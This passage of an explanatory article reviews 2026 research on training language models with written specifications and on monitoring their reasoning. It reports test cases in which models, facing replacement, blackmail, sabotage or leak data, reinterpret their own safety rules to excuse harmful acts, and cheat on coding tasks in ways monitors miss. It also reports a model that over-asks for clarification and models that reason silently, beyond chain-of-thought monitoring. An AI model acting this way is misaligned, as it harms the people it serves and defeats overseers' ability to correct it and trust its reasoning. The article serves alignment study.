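4. The researchers delete the rules from the requests and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted.
5. RL then rewards answers that the second model scores highly against the rules.

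In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

o1 refused more harmful requests than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and it also turned away fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety situations as well. But o1 reasoned before answering and GPT-4o did not, so the comparison can't show how much the written rules contributed.

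Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found limits to the method in smaller models. They used seven reasoning models as "teachers" to write training answers, then trained six "student" models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on those answers. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students were also inconsistent. For many of the harmful requests that a student complied with at first, more than half of its eight sampled answers were safe.

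When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal activations were closer to those of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one whose activations had moved furthest from the earlier model's. This reduced the share of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 8% and 11%. The students seem to have learned to reason about the rules without fully losing the habits the rules were meant to replace. The problem may well be milder in OpenAI's model, because the students were small models that copied another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained its model on the model's own reasoning.

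### One set of cheeses, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a language model on machine-written documents that discuss its specification, a written account of how it should behave and why. This training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, and before fine-tuning, in which it learns from example conversations.

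Their first experiment is close to a language version of CoinRun. The example conversations express preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they value American things. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

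The two models generalized differently. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect when no cheese conversations followed them.

This is direct evidence that an explicit statement can determine which of two values a network learns when the examples fit both. It concerns the goal itself, unlike most of the tests of logic and programs. But the documents worked for either value, so a specification built on a bad value would presumably have generalized just as well.

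The second experiment tested for "agentic misalignment". An AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The example conversations were very different from this scenario, since each had one question and one answer and involved no tools. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

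| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the researchers' version of deliberative alignment. It includes the fine-tuning stage but not the RL stage, so the full method might have done better. Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result.

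The advantage also depends on how much other training the model gets. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result, not counting the documents. With the largest sets of conversations, Qwen3-32B trained only on conversations that included written reasoning did about as well as the version that also got the documents, because both took almost no misaligned actions. Either the documents no longer helped or the test had become too easy to show that they did.

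### Rules, reasons and excuses

Developers disagree about what a specification should contain. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on explained values, and OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. A model that knows why a rule exists might work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. But values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and a longer list of rules would at least cover more cases.

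Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training for each. Both longer specifications reduced misaligned actions compared with the rules alone.

They also read the models' reasoning and found what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

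| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Specifications with reasons did better than equally long ones with subrules, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. For Qwen3-32B, though, the gap was only two percentage points. Subrules also helped somewhat, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from making the rules more specific, even without reasons.

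Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found almost no benefit from reasons in a later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. One version of the constitution gave no reasons. Another stated only that the constitution assigned these rules to the model. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

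The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been turned into maths problems. On new requests of this kind, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the rules were at 60% by then, and had roughly caught up with the original after 120 steps. The choice of constitution made little difference.

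The rules did change how the models explained themselves. In 92% of their harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. Arguing that the rules do not apply closely resembles policy misuse, and it was about as common when the rules came with reasons as when they did not.

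The two studies do not clearly contradict each other, because they tested different things. Li and colleagues tested an unfamiliar situation after training that was consistent with the specification. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded the models for breaking the rules, which is a wrong reward rather than goal misgeneralization. Loyalty to one country is also a strained reason for honesty, and a better reason might have held up better. Khursheed and colleagues ran the training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

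Some effects of the earlier training survived a separate round of RL that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. Afterward, the models that had learned the rules also cheated on new coding tasks, but on written tasks unlike those, they cheated about half as often as the original model.

### Demonstrations with and without explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put the reasons into the example answers. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a test gave it a motive and an opportunity.

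They first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI avoided the unethical option. This reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions to act openly and within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The AI still took the right action in every example, but more often explained the ethical considerations behind it. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

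| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations are the most interesting for generalization. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI advises the user. The AI faces no threat and takes no action itself, yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

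Training a model directly on a test situation can make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

#### Varied training

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came mainly from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so it gave the model little guidance on how to behave as an agent. The failure plausibly parallels CoinRun, because "behave well in chats" and "behave well" fit such data equally well.

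To test the effect of variety in training data, researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing RL conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. The model still improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent tests. The additions contained no new principles or reasons, so variety evidently helps on its own.

### Tests by other groups

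Anthropic has a stake in these results because they support the kind of constitution it already uses. Several researchers, including Kutasov, worked on both *Model Spec Midtraining* and *Teaching Claude Why*, and Claude models wrote much of the training data for the second. Unfavourable findings have still come out, in a study by Khursheed and colleagues that an Anthropic researcher supervised.

#### A shipping charter

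*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside test. It is set in an invented world where an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter based on fairness, and another described AIs that minimize cost. Both motives led to the same choice in the fine-tuning examples, but to different choices in the test cases.

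With GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, the documents broke the tie as intended. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about costs chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These results confirm the main finding of the cheese experiment in a new setting and with a much larger model.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents. Changing 2% of the levels in CoinRun also had a large effect, but there it corrected the goal. In both cases, a few examples that separated two goals had a disproportionate influence. Written principles therefore seem most useful where designers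 can't supply such examples, and they offer little protection if mistaken examples get into the training data.

Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change, because in conversation the versions with and without the conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about equally often. A written specification makes the intended goal easy to read, but a model's ability to recite that goal is weak evidence that the model pursues it.

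RL weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model, the documents increased charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8% after RL on the same ambiguous cases. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through RL. Their RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference.

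#### Gemini and o4-mini

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes experiments that also adapted the Anthropic methods, using Gemini 3 Flash and four tests that differed from the training data. Training on example conversations improved the results on all four. Training on synthetic documents improved most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations, but the team first spent weeks getting no benefit and often damaging the model's abilities. The early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

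One of the team's mistakes shows how a sensible principle can turn into a bad rule. To teach "appropriate agency", the researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the data contained too few clear requests to show when the principle did not apply, so the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

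OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, or the same number about AIs that behaved badly. The documents about good behaviour helped on questions close to the training material. But after training in reasoning, the two kinds of document led to similar behaviour in most conversation tests, and the agent tests showed no significant difference on average. The documents described particular scenarios rather than a full specification, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training. The result is therefore stronger evidence against training on stories alone than against the combination that Li and colleagues used.

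### Is the structure responsible?

The compositional reading of these results is that the model learns each principle and reason as a reusable part and combines these parts to handle a new situation. At least three other explanations have some support.

The first explanation is that the model copies better answers. Claude wrote the advice data in several steps, and in the last step it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Answer quality therefore matters, but the researchers report no version in which Claude rewrote the answers without the constitution, so we can't tell whether the written principles or the extra revision produced the gain.

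The second is a change in the model's picture of what AIs are like. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it partly relied on ideas about AIs from pretraining. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned actions, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar situations. Training on a large mixture of such stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories had no list of rules to recombine, although many narrated the characters' reasons.

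The third possible explanation is that any material about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent. OpenAI's researchers suggest this because their models often did better after training on documents about badly behaved AIs than after training on no extra documents. It can't explain the cheese experiment, in which two sets of documents pushed models towards different values.

A sharper test is whether a model follows a rule it has read about but never seen in its fine-tuning examples. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. The documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed AIs obeying the two clauses with documents that only described such behavior. In another experiment,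 models read about an invented version of Python, and then fine-tuning on half of its rules made them follow the other half less often. So models can apply a rule from its description to some extent, but much less reliably than a rule they have seen in use.

The study by Khursheed and colleagues also gives reasons to doubt that the parts work separately. Learning the constitution slowed the models' slide into harmful answers, but a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much. Later training often weakened the models' preference for America. If the third constitution's other rules had really depended on that preference, we would expect them to weaken more in the model trained on that constitution than in the other two, but the researchers found no consistent difference.

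None of these studies varied the structure of a document while keeping its content the same. A study could do this by attaching each reason to the wrong rule. If models use the link between a rule and its reason, models trained on the scrambled document should generalize worse. If they generalize just as well, the benefit must come from something else, such as the document's tone or subject matter.

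### Reasoning that nobody can read

Researchers discovered policy misuse by reading what models wrote before they acted. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for such excuses during training, to help people catch a model that is learning to break its rules. But in the same study, after the RL that rewarded cheating, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models that had learned the rules, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

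The written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

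One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

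A model that can do this much without writing might also weigh its principles, or find reasons to ignore them, without leaving a record. An answer that cites the right principle would then be weaker evidence that the principle determined what the model did. This matters particularly for *Teaching Claude Why* because the reasoning in its training examples was the explanation that users see, and training on such explanations could improve a model's explanations more than its motives. But blackmail and sabotage fell, so behaviour improved too, at least in the situations tested.

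The training methods may affect how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing out steps, and that RL and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. All the methods described here use model-generated data, and deliberative alignment trains directly on the chain of thought. Li and colleagues' method can avoid training on the chain of thought. In their agent tests on both Qwen models, training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning still outperformed training on conversations with it.
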